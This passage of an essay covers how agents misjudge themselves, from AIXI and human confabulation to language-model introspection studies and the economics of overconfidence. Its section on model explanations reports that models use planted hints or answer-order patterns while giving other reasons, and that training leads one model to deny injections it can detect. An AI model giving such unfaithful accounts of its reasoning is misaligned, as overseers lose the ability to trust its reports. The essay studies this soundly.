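The main objection to this explanation is that reality should eventually surprise people who are badly wrong. If the woman thinks quick recovery without medicine is rare, and it keeps happening, she should notice. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein began *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (2018), an earlier draft of their paper, with this objection.

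They reply that most such mismatches are "statistical gorillas", which appear only when someone adds up many unremarkable events. No single quick recovery is surprising. The woman would have to count them to see that there have been too many, and she has no reason to. Improbability alone does not alert her, because improbable things happen all the time. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is extremely unlikely, but people suspect the coin only when another explanation comes to mind, as it would after 1,000 heads in a row. Similarly, a driver who means to go north from Paris but heads south will pass many villages without a thought before being startled by a sign for Marseille.

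In some cases there is no mismatch to notice. Schwartzstein (2009), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, imagines a student who meets people either at work, where nobody is friendly, or in their free time, when everybody is. He meets professors mostly at work. Out of 100 meetings, suppose that they divide as follows:

| | At work (never friendly) | In free time (always friendly) | Share who are friendly |
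|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 25 | 10 | 29% |
| Other people | 25 | 40 | 62% |

If someone notices people's jobs but not the setting in which he meets them, he will conclude that professors are less friendly than other people. He will then expect 29% of the professors he meets to be friendly, and 29% of them will be. His forecasts are right on average, so they give him no sign that he has the cause wrong.

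Schwartzstein also considers a student whose attention varies, so that he sometimes notices the setting by chance. This student eventually learns that the setting matters. How quickly he learns depends on how hard his observations are to explain without the setting, not on how biased his view of professors is, so even a very biased student can learn very slowly.

The objection is still partly right. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues accept that some events are impossible to ignore, such as a mushroom cloud on the horizon, and that a bald man may simply notice that he is still bald. Their result also depends on the person giving the truth a probability of exactly zero. If she gave it even a small probability, she would think the evidence might be useful, and her error could last only if attending to that evidence took real effort, as it does in Hanna and colleagues' model.

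The experiments also suggest that a larger mismatch improves detection less than one might expect. Just over half of Simons and Chabris's observers noticed the unexpected event, but the chest-thumping gorilla was noticed little more often than the one that only walked past. Among the farmers whose own pods the researchers sorted, the best size typically yielded over 30% more seaweed than the worst, yet most farmers had no opinion about pod size.

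People seem more likely to notice a mismatch when it affects something they already track. The economist Steven Levitt studied a bagel seller who baked sensible quantities but consistently set poor prices, a mistake Levitt found in the seller's own records. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out that a seller has to add up his profits, if only to pay his taxes. The total would differ from what he expected if he misjudged how many bagels he would sell at his usual price, but not if he misjudged how many he would sell at a better price that he wasn't charging.

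## What a self-model leaves out

The bagel seller misjudged his customers and the seaweed farmers misjudged their pods, but agents also misjudge themselves. A self-model can leave the agent out of the world altogether, contain an invented account of how the agent works, or include an ability the agent has lost.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learner, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as a standard for intelligent behaviour in an unknown world. It treats the world as a computer program that responds to each of its actions with an observation and a reward. It doesn't know which program, so it starts with all of them and gives shorter ones more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. AIXI drops every program that disagrees with what it has observed, then takes the action that leads to the most reward on average across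 the programs that remain.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to a man playing a video game. He watches the screen and presses buttons, but he is not in the game, and nothing in it can change how he thinks. The paper calls such agents "dualistic". A real agent is part of the world it acts on and is made of the same materials as everything else.

Suppose a cleaning robot chose its actions as AIXI does, and water on its circuit board would change how it chooses. Each of its hypotheses describes what it would observe and what reward it would receive after any series of actions. It could learn that its wheels respond badly after a splash, but none of its hypotheses describes a splash that changes its choices, because they all take its actions as given. When it plans, it also assumes that it will pick the best action at every later step. In *Formalizing Embeddedness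 Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say that AIXI believes nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy, the rule by which it chooses.

AIXI also has a misspecified model whenever it is part of the world. Its hypothesis space contains only worlds that a computer program can simulate, at least by ever closer approximation, and no such program can simulate AIXI itself. Calculating AIXI's weights exactly requires knowing which programs run forever without producing another observation, and Alan Turing proved that no program can settle that question in every case. No program can therefore simulate a world that contains AIXI, because it would have to work out what AIXI does there. The true world starts with a weight of zero, like the shopkeeper's software fault, and no evidence can raise it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the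 same point about two such agents that meet. Each is part of the other's environment, so each faces an environment outside its hypothesis space.

AIXI still predicts nearly as well as the best program on its list, even if every program on the list is false. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian learner's predictions can never fall far behind those of any hypothesis it started with. For example, if a program began with a weight of 1/1,024, AIXI's total prediction error can exceed that program's by at most 10 bits, however long the history. AIXI's actions have no such guarantee, because the known proofs that it acts well assume that the truth is on the list. Without that assumption, the weights it gives to programs may also swing back and forth for ever, and it may be wrong about what causes what.

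An obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI and prove that it can fail to learn even a world in which each observation repeats the preceding action. In their proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure. A small change, making the probabilities add up to 1, lets the agent learn any world without randomness.

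Wyeth and Hutter prefer another repair, reflective AIXI. It has to overcome a problem that Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a mapmaker who must draw a road before a crew builds it. The crew will look at the map and build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right. Players of rock-paper-scissors face a similar problem, since anyone who can predict an opponent's move can beat it. They can solve it by choosing at random, because the prediction that each move has a 1/3 chance remains true even when both players know it. Reflective AIXI uses an imaginary device that answers questions about agents that use the same device, and answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. The agent can then include agents like itself in its hypothesis space, but it still needs unlimited computing power.

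No real agent closely resembles AIXI, but real agents are too big to model themselves in full. In Demski and Garrabrant's words, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A self-model that included every detail of the agent would have to be as big as the agent, leaving no room for anything else. A short description might fit. A woman could know all the physical laws that govern her brain, for example, but could not use them to work out her next thought. Every real self-model is therefore simplified, and the agent has to explain its own behaviour from an incomplete account.

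### Reasons for choices that people never made

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often *confabulate* explanations for their own behaviour, meaning they make them up without intending to deceive. In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

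The shoppers' reasons may have been partly true. Someone who says she chose a pair because it felt softer may be reporting a real impression, but she is mistaken about what caused it. People seem to know their impressions better than they know the causes, and they may not notice this difference.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in three trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time and still had not detected 70% after the experiment ended. Researchers call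 this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. For example, someone might praise earrings that the face she chose wasn't wearing. Others mentioned features of the face they had actually chosen, so at least some of what they said came from their original choice. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared explanations for real and swapped choices on measures such as certainty, detail and emotion, and found no significant difference. A listener therefore can't tell a confabulated reason from a real one by how confident it sounds.

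Choice blindness also occurs beyond faces. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which shoppers tasted two jams or teas, chose one, and then explained their choice while tasting the other, because the experimenters had turned over a double-ended jar. Later experiments found the effect in moral decisions and reports of symptoms. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people sometimes come to prefer the option the experimenter swapped in.

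*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that poor memory of which face they chose cannot by itself produce the effect in participants. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they detect some swaps covertly, so participants may have noticed more than they reported. If so, choice blindness resembles the results of the experiments on the eye's blind spot, in which the brain held information about the gap that people did not use in their decisions.

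The experiments show that people can explain a choice just as convincingly when they don't know the real reason for it, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that they do. The experiments don't prove that people invent their reasons when nobody has tricked them. A participant who keeps her real choice may explain it correctly.

### How language models explain their answers

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. Researchers can test its explanations much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people's, by controlling what influences an answer and then asking for the reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2023 experiment in which every multiple-choice example in the prompt listed the correct answer first. The models then tended to choose the first answer. Their explanations gave other reasons and generally didn't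 mention the pattern, just as the shoppers didn't mention the position of the stockings. In other experiments, researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared how a language model added two numbers with how it said it had added them. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59 and traced the internal steps that led to its answer, 95. One set of steps estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.

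The shoppers and the model both gave a standard account of how someone would do the task, and in both cases it differed from what had actually happened. The model had learned from many written descriptions of carrying, but it had probably seen no descriptions of its own internal method. The shoppers, too, knew why people usually prefer one pair of stockings to another. The evidence about the model is more direct, because the researchers could examine its calculation, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had to infer the cause from which stockings people chose.

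The comparison does not show that the model experienced carrying the 1, or that it believed its explanation as a person would. The word "confabulation" describes only how an explanation relates to its cause.

### Can a model detect its own internal states?

A model that can't describe its methods might still detect something about its current state. Lindsey (2026, first published in 2025) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. Activations are the long lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations that followed a request to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for that word. He added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought".

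A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly. The order matters because a model with the pattern for "bread" in its activations is likely to start writing about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own text. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It and the other released models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In one failed trial, a model injected with "ocean" denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injection.

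Lindsey also ran a test that resembles choice blindness. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident, but if he had also added the pattern for bread to its earlier activations, it tended to call the word intentional. The model therefore used some trace of its earlier state to judge whether it had intended the word. Johansson's participants mostly failed to check in this way, even though nobody had altered the traces of their earlier choice.

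Researchers have since disagreed about what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen and Llama. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither named the right concept in more than 14% at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partly recognised the concepts, their wrong guesses should have been related to the right answers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

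Injections also made Qwen more likely to accept false claims about itself. At one setting, it agreed in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, but it reported injected thoughts more often than that. A general readiness to agree may therefore explain some of the effect, but not all of it.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides evidence that models can sometimes recover the concept as well. The researchers injected a concept early in the conversation and removed it before asking their question. The model had to answer with the concept's number in a freshly shuffled list, so a tendency to write related words could not by itself produce the right answer. The answers still carried information about which concept the researchers had injected.

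*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a different objection. In Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four models often reported altered activations in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The paper also points out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeded a threshold. Its reports would be accurate, but it would not represent itself as a thing with activations.

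*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced a mechanism behind the reports in a model called Gemma. Some internal features promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates other features, which suppress this default so the model can answer "yes". The ability to detect injections appears only after the later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before then, the model reports an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Some of that later training also leads the model to deny injections it could detect. When researchers removed the internal direction that leads the model to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%.

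These results support a limited kind of self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed. For instance, a model can learn to predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same behaviour can, but a model's judgements about grammar match its own internal probabilities no better than they match other models'. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, likewise concludes that models can have special access to their own states in certain tasks, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable. Detecting an injected pattern is different from knowing how one reached an answer. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing the second ability by checking whether a model's decision and its report about that decision share the same internal computation. The explanation about carrying the 1 would presumably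 fail that test.

### Patients who do not know that they are paralysed

A stroke can paralyse one side of a person's body and leave her convinced she can move it. The neurologist Joseph Babinski named this condition *anosognosia* in 1914, after seeing two patients with paralysed left sides. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes patients who say they can raise the paralysed arm, walk or climb stairs. When a doctor asks them to try, they may deny that they failed or insist that they moved. *The neurological implications of metacognition* reports that the condition affects between 10% and 18% of patients with weakness on one side shortly after a stroke.

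Anosognosia meets both conditions for an epistemic blind spot. A patient who tries to walk on a paralysed leg will fall, and nothing in her self-model indicates that the leg no longer works. Unlike the farmers, she can't correct the error by looking at the evidence, even when a doctor points it out.

Some researchers have explained anosognosia as a defence against distress. In the 1950s, Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn asked patients' relatives what the patients had been like before their illness. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, those who were unaware of their paralysis had more often coped with problems by denying them. This gives the explanation some support, but relatives who have just watched someone deny a paralysis may remember earlier denials more readily.

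A wish to be healthy also doesn't explain why the condition mostly follows damage to the right side of the brain, since people with damage to the left presumably have the same wish. This argument is weakened by the fact that damage on the left often impairs language, which makes patients harder to question. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) provides other evidence against a purely emotional explanation. Patients can be unaware of one problem and aware of another, whereas a general need to deny illness should make them unaware of both. Stimulating the balance organs, for example with water in the ear, can also alter such disorders of awareness, and it is hard to see why that would change what a patient wishes were true.

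Another explanation is that patients no longer receive the sensations that would normally make them aware that the limb is weak. That might explain why they do not notice the paralysis at first, but not why they continue to deny it after seeing that the arm has not moved. Some patients may feel a phantom movement, as people sometimes do in a limb they have lost. Others may have wider mental impairments that prevent them from drawing the right conclusion.

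A more specific proposal concerns how the brain monitors movement. When a healthy person tries to raise her arm, her brain compares the intended movement with the actual one and produces an error signal if they differ. If a stroke damages this comparison, she still forms the intention but receives no error signal, so it seems to her that the arm moved. This resembles the suggestion that people trust the filled-in image at the eye's blind spot because no signal from that region can contradict it. *The neurological implications of metacognition* adds that emotion may influence the process, so the two kinds of explanation can both be partly right. To study that influence, Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) induced positive and negative emotions in patients in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*.

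It is also unclear whether anosognosia is a defect of self-awareness in particular. Many patients with damage to the right side of the brain have neglect, a condition in which they ignore everything on their left. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* finds that patients seem unaware of their neglect more often than of their paralysis. One would expect the opposite if the right side of the brain had a special role in representing the self. Unawareness of paralysis may therefore be a by-product of neglect, or one example of a more general failure to notice what the right side of the brain no longer does.

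The comparison mechanism has a limited parallel in Gemma, whose answer also stays at its default unless an error signal overrides it. But the patient wrongly reports that she still has an ability she lost through injury, while Gemma's denials partly reflect training to refuse. Saying that a language model "has anosognosia" would suggest a common cause, and there is no evidence of one.

### The bias blind spot

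Healthy people also overlook defects in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 24 Stanford students to read about eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated the average American's susceptibility at 6.75 and their own at 5.31. Another 30 students rated their classmates at 5.85 and themselves at 5.05, a smaller gap.

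In a further study, 91 students rated themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them (87%) placed themselves above the average student overall. After reading that most people overrate themselves in this way, only 24% of the 79 accepted that their ratings were too favourable, while 63% called them accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of these students were better than average, so not all of them were wrong to deny the bias, but it is very unlikely that so many were right.

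The effect is well established. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found it for every bias they tested in two experiments with 1,057 people in total, and they cite a successful series of preregistered replications. Pronin and colleagues had not found the effect for shortcomings people can easily notice in themselves, such as procrastination. The replications, which were larger, did find it for those shortcomings, though it was smaller than for biases.

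Intelligence does not protect people from blind spots about their own biases. In both of Mandel's experiments, people who scored higher on a test of reasoning had slightly larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20. They might have been right to consider themselves less biased, so Mandel and colleagues also measured the biases directly. People with larger blind spots were no less biased, except in one of the six tests. Richard West and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2012. Most biases still become weaker as cognitive ability rises, as the LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out in correcting the magazine's account.

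Researchers disagree about why people notice bias more readily in others than in themselves. Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, emphasises trust in introspection. A person checks herself for bias by searching her thoughts for a biased motive, and when she finds none, she concludes that she has been fair. But bias usually works unconsciously, so she would usually find none even if she were biased. She has to judge other people by their behaviour, which can reveal their bias. People also tend to assume that they see things as they are, so they attribute disagreement to the other side's bias.

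In a 2007 study, Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that people reported relying more on introspection when they judged themselves, and more on general behaviour when they judged others. Mandel and colleagues found only a weak version of this. Their participants relied more on general behaviour than on introspection whether they were judging themselves or others, though the difference was smaller when they judged themselves. Differences in how much people relied on introspection accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots. This counts against introspection as the main reason some people have larger blind spots than others. It is weaker evidence about why nearly everyone has one, since a habit everyone shared could cause blind spots without explaining why their size varies. People may also be poor at reporting how they reached these judgements, as Nisbett and Wilson would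 predict.

Mandel and colleagues prefer to attribute much of the effect to the wording of the questions. Participants read that people in general show a bias, then rate the average person. They may just be repeating what they read, which does not commit them to any view of themselves. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the middle of the scale, but only 50% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more. Pronin's first survey offers some support, because the students rated a parent as no more biased than themselves, although generosity toward family is an equally natural explanation.

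The wording probably contributes, but some of this evidence is ambiguous. People know more about themselves than about an average stranger, so their ratings of themselves should vary more whatever the wording. The wording is also a weaker explanation for the last of Pronin and colleagues' studies, in which students judged one particular person. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the researchers told one member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the high scorer considered the test more valid. These students thought that the score had influenced their partner's opinion (4.30 out of 7) more than their own (3.57). The study was small, however, and answers to a second question about bias showed no reliable difference.

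### Errors in a language model's own output

Language models seem to show a similar difference between self and other. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave models the same error in two places. They often corrected it in a user's message but often carried on as if it were right when it appeared in text they treated as their own output. According to a follow-up, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this "self-correction blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 models with publicly available weights. Tsui also found it in commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the problem in current ones.

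The models were capable of correcting the errors, since they corrected the same ones for users. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot fell by 89.3%. "But" and "However" helped less. Tsui suggests that the models' training data contained few examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake, so the models rarely produced the words that begin a correction, and without those words they did not make one. This explanation fits the effect of "Wait", but it does not explain why a model fails to make a correction in its own text that it can make elsewhere.

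Tsui's finding partly resembles the bias blind spot. In both cases, the agent treats the same kind of fault differently when the fault is its own, and being able to recognise it in others does not help. Otherwise, the two have little in common except a name. Pronin's participants judged themselves and defended that judgement, perhaps to protect their self-image or because they trusted introspection. Tsui's models continued a text without checking it and made no judgement about their own reliability. Adding one word was usually enough to make them check, whereas only about a quarter of Pronin's students admitted that the bias had affected them, even after being given a full description of it.

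## How a false view of oneself distorts learning about the world

The bias blind spot is a mistake about oneself, but a false self-model can also cause mistakes about other things. Someone who overrates her ability will often get worse results than she expects. If she never doubts her ability, she has to blame something else, such as her colleagues or the economy. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) analyzes what happens when she then acts on that conclusion.

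In their model, a person repeatedly chooses an action and sees a result. The result depends on her action, her ability, chance, and a fixed fact about the world that she doesn't know, called the *state*. A better state improves her results and also changes which action is best. She starts with accurate expectations about the state and updates them by Bayes' rule. Her only mistake is being certain that her ability is higher than it is, which makes her model misspecified, like the shopkeeper's.

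### A manager who loses faith in her team

Suppose a manager decides each week how much freedom to give her team. Better teams work best with more freedom, and a team of quality 2, say, works best with freedom of 2. Average output follows a simple rule:

output = manager's ability + team's quality − 0.8 × mismatch

The mismatch is the gap between the freedom she gives the team and the freedom that suits it. (The model needs a loss that curves smoothly near zero, but this hardly affects the figures.) Her ability and the team's quality are both 0, so the best level of freedom for her to choose is 0, which gives an average output of 0. But she is certain that her ability is 1.

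At first she judges the team correctly, gives it freedom of 0, and expects an output of 1, but she gets 0. Because she is sure of her own ability, she concludes that the team is worse than she thought. A team quality of −0.56 would explain the result, since the team itself would lower output by 0.56 and having too much freedom would lower it by another 0.44.

She therefore reduces the team's freedom to −0.56. This creates a real mismatch, so output falls to −0.44, when she had expected 0.44. She is disappointed again and thinks even less of the team. The table follows her on the simplifying assumption, which Heidhues and colleagues also use, that she keeps to each choice until chance averages out:

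| Choice | Freedom she gives | Output she expects | Output she gets | Team quality she infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Second | −0.56 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −1.05 |
| Third | −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.84 | −1.49 |
| Tenth | −3.27 | −2.27 | −2.61 | −3.46 |
| In the long run | −5 | −4 | −4 | −5 |

Overrating herself by 1 leads her to underrate the team by 5 and lose 4 every week. If she could not change the team's freedom, she would underrate the team by only 0.56 and lose nothing.

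The final error is large because she has to explain losses that she doesn't know she is causing. If she underrates the team by *x*, her output falls short by 1 because of her overconfidence and by 0.8*x* because of the mismatch. She attributes both losses to the team, so *x* = 1 + 0.8*x*, which gives *x* = 5. She chooses worse when a mismatch does more damage. If each unit of mismatch reduced output by 0.5 instead of 0.8, she would underrate the team by 2 and lose 1 from the mismatch. If it reduced output by 0.9, she would underrate the team by 10 and lose 9.

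Heidhues and colleagues compare this process to what the management writers Manzoni and Barsoux call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome". A manager responds to a subordinate's disappointing work with tighter control and duller tasks, which make the subordinate less motivated and the work worse. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that a government might also respond to drug problems with harsher policies that make the problems worse. These examples fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because a manager with an accurate view of herself could also react badly to poor work.

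The model also predicts that overconfident people will sometimes give up too easily, although people usually associate overconfidence with persisting too long. Suppose the manager could move to a job worth −1 a week. By the end she would take it, because she thinks −4 is the best she can do with this team. A manager who knew her ability would stay and get 0. Heidhues and colleagues say they have found no direct evidence of this effect.

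### Stable beliefs and Berk–Nash equilibrium

The manager stops revising her opinion at −5 because she then gets the output she expects. This is a *stable belief*, meaning that when she takes the action that seems best to her, she gets the average result she expects. If she held any other opinion of the team, the output would keep surprising her. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the agent's beliefs are certain to settle on the stable belief.

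They adapted the idea from Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. The name refers to the statistician Robert Berk, who studied what Bayesians come to believe when their models exclude the truth, and to the game theorist John Nash. An agent is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium when two things hold:

- Her action is the best one, given what she believes.
- Her belief is the closest fit to the results of that action, among the possibilities she considers.

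Esponda and Pouzo measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible result, they divide its true probability by the probability the agent's model gives it and take the logarithm. They then average the logarithms, weighting each by the result's true probability. The divergence is zero if the model gives every result its true probability and positive otherwise. Since the agent's actions affect her results, they also affect which belief fits best. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it does so at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may never settle down.

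The best-fitting explanation can still be a poor one. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student's first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so a bad one tends to be followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one, whatever she says. But she attributes every change to her comments. Because she mostly criticises bad performances and praises good ones, the best-fitting explanation is that criticism helps and praise harms. She therefore starts criticising some fairly good performances too.

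### Why underrating oneself does less harm

Now suppose the manager is certain that her ability is −1. She gives the team freedom of 0, expects an output of −1, and gets 0. She concludes that the team's quality is 5 and that more freedom would raise output. She raises its freedom to 5 and expects an output of 4, but the mismatch reduces output to −4. She then lowers her estimate of the team's quality to about 0.56. When she gives it freedom of 0.56, she expects an output of −0.44 and gets it. She ends up overrating the team by 0.56 and losing 0.44 a week.

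Both managers lower their own output by acting on a false opinion of the team. For the overconfident manager, the loss adds to her disappointment and moves her opinion of the team further from the truth. The underconfident manager has been doing better than she expected, so the loss cancels part of the surprise and moves her opinion back towards the truth. If she overrates the team by *x*, she loses 0.8*x* of output, and the two together must equal the 1 by which she underrates herself. So *x* + 0.8*x* = 1, and *x* is about 0.56.

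Heidhues and colleagues prove that, with output rules of this kind, someone who underrates herself always loses less than the size of her error, while someone who overrates herself can lose any multiple of it.

### Why the manager does not find out

An error with attentional stability lasts because the agent ignores the evidence against it, but the overconfident manager studies all her results. She can even check her beliefs by comparing each week's output with what she would have predicted from her final opinion of the team. If she is right, the differences should look random. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, over an unlimited number of weeks, the differences exactly match the pattern she expects.

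She passes this check because she has stopped varying her choices. When she gives the team freedom of −5, she expects an output of −4 and gets it. If she gave it freedom of 0, she would expect −8 but get 0. If someone forced her to do this now and then, she would see that something was wrong. Like someone in a learning trap, she has no reason to try it herself, because she expects it to lower output by 4.

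In the early weeks, she gave the team freedom of 0, and those weeks went much better than her final opinion implies. They don't affect the check because their share of the record shrinks toward zero as the record grows. If she examined them separately, she might notice the conflict. Heidhues and colleagues cannot say whether she would pass a check based on how quickly her beliefs settled, but they doubt that many people would run one.

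Other people can also supply the missing variation. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of government limit this kind of mistake when the parties blame disappointing results on opposite causes, because each party reverses the other's policies.

### When the mistake does no harm

Overconfidence does no harm in the long run if results depend only on a combination of ability and the state. Suppose the manager decides how hard to work rather than how much freedom to give, and the right amount of work depends on the total ability of her and her team. She overrates herself by 1 and comes to underrate the team by 1, so she estimates the total correctly and chooses the right amount of work.

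Heidhues and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only kind of case in which people with false beliefs about their ability always end up making the best choice. In statistics, being unable to separate two causes usually makes learning harder, but here it protects the manager because she never needs to separate them. She would lose this protection if she later had to decide whether to do an important job herself or give it to someone on the team.

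### A laboratory test

In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022) tested the model on 171 men, mostly students at the University of Bonn. They recruited only men because earlier research had found men to be more overconfident than women. Participants took a ten-minute IQ test and, a week later, estimated how they had ranked. Of the 171, 79 overrated themselves, by 29 percentiles on average, 79 underrated themselves, by 20 on average, and 13 estimated their rank correctly.

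Participants then played six rounds of a guessing game, with four attempts in each round to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After each guess they saw a payoff, which was higher if they had ranked higher on the IQ test, if the hidden number was higher, and if their guess was closer to it. Their rank corresponded to ability, the hidden number to the state, and the error in their guess to the mismatch. Printed tables showed which combinations of rank and number fitted each payoff, so participants didn't need to do the arithmetic and could reconsider their rank. The researchers told everyone that 0 was the best first guess.

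In three of the rounds, each payoff reflected the latest guess. In the other three, every payoff reflected the first guess, and participants knew this. They could still misjudge the number in these rounds, but their later guesses couldn't mislead them further. The table shows how far the overconfident participants' later guesses were from their first:

| Type of round | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
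|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff reflects the latest guess | −3.7 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
| Payoff reflects the first guess | −3.4 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

On average, the first guess of 0 was correct, so these participants moved away from the truth. They kept doing so only when their own guesses affected the feedback. The fall from the second guess to the fourth is statistically clear, though the last step alone is not. The underconfident participants also behaved as the model predicts. When the payoff reflected their latest guess, their guesses started 2.8 too high and fell to 1.3. The 13 who knew their rank stayed close to the right number.

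The overconfident participants' errors were about 40% smaller than the model predicted, apparently because many of them revised their opinion of themselves. By the end, they overrated their rank by 16.5 percentiles on average instead of 29, and 18% of them ranked themselves correctly. Götte and Kozakiewicz then used each man's second guess to estimate his revised opinion of himself. With this adjustment, the model explained 73.5% of the variation in the third and fourth guesses, up from 52.3%. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because a person's guesses within a round tend to be similar.

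A year later, 155 other men played the same game, but their payoffs depended on the rank of a stranger. Those who overrated the stranger made the same kind of mistake, but their final guesses were about 1.1 closer to the right number than those of men who had overrated themselves. Of the men who overrated the stranger, 27% ended up with the right rank for him, while 18% of the overconfident men ended up with the right rank for themselves. Among those who had started too low, 18% corrected their opinion of the stranger and 30% corrected their opinion of themselves. People seem more willing to revise their view of themselves when the news is good.

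### Would she never doubt herself?

The model assumes that the manager never revises her view of her own ability, but the experiment shows that some people do revise theirs. Heidhues and colleagues reply that many psychologists consider people extremely reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves. They add that overconfidence is common even among chief executives, who get plenty of feedback. If people kept learning until they were right, overconfidence should be rare among them.

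They also show that the manager can start out unsure of her ability and still end up with the same false beliefs. Suppose she sees total output and also gets an impression of how much more she contributed than the team did. Total output is her contribution plus the team's, and the impression is her contribution minus the team's, so the average of the two should equal her own contribution. But if she overestimates the difference by 2, the average will be too high by 1. She will come to overrate herself by 1 and underrate the team by 5, as before. People do seem to misjudge contributions this way. When researchers asked married couples what share of the chores each did, the answers typically added up to more than 100%.

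This reply makes the manager's overconfidence easier to believe, but it still requires her never to discover that her impression of her own contribution is biased.

Other experiments give the model mixed support. *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning* (Özyılmaz, 2023) reports an experiment in which 210 people repeatedly chose how much to invest in a project whose profits depended on its unknown quality and on their rank in an IQ test. At the start, 30% were certain that they ranked in a higher fifth than they did. By the end, these people were investing about 10 points too little on a scale from 0 to 100, as the model predicts. But those whose feedback depended on their own investments did no worse than those whose feedback did not, which goes against the idea that acting on a mistake makes it grow. Of the overconfident participants, 22% came to accept that their true rank was possible.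 Özyılmaz suggests that people learned more about themselves when their choices affected the feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant.

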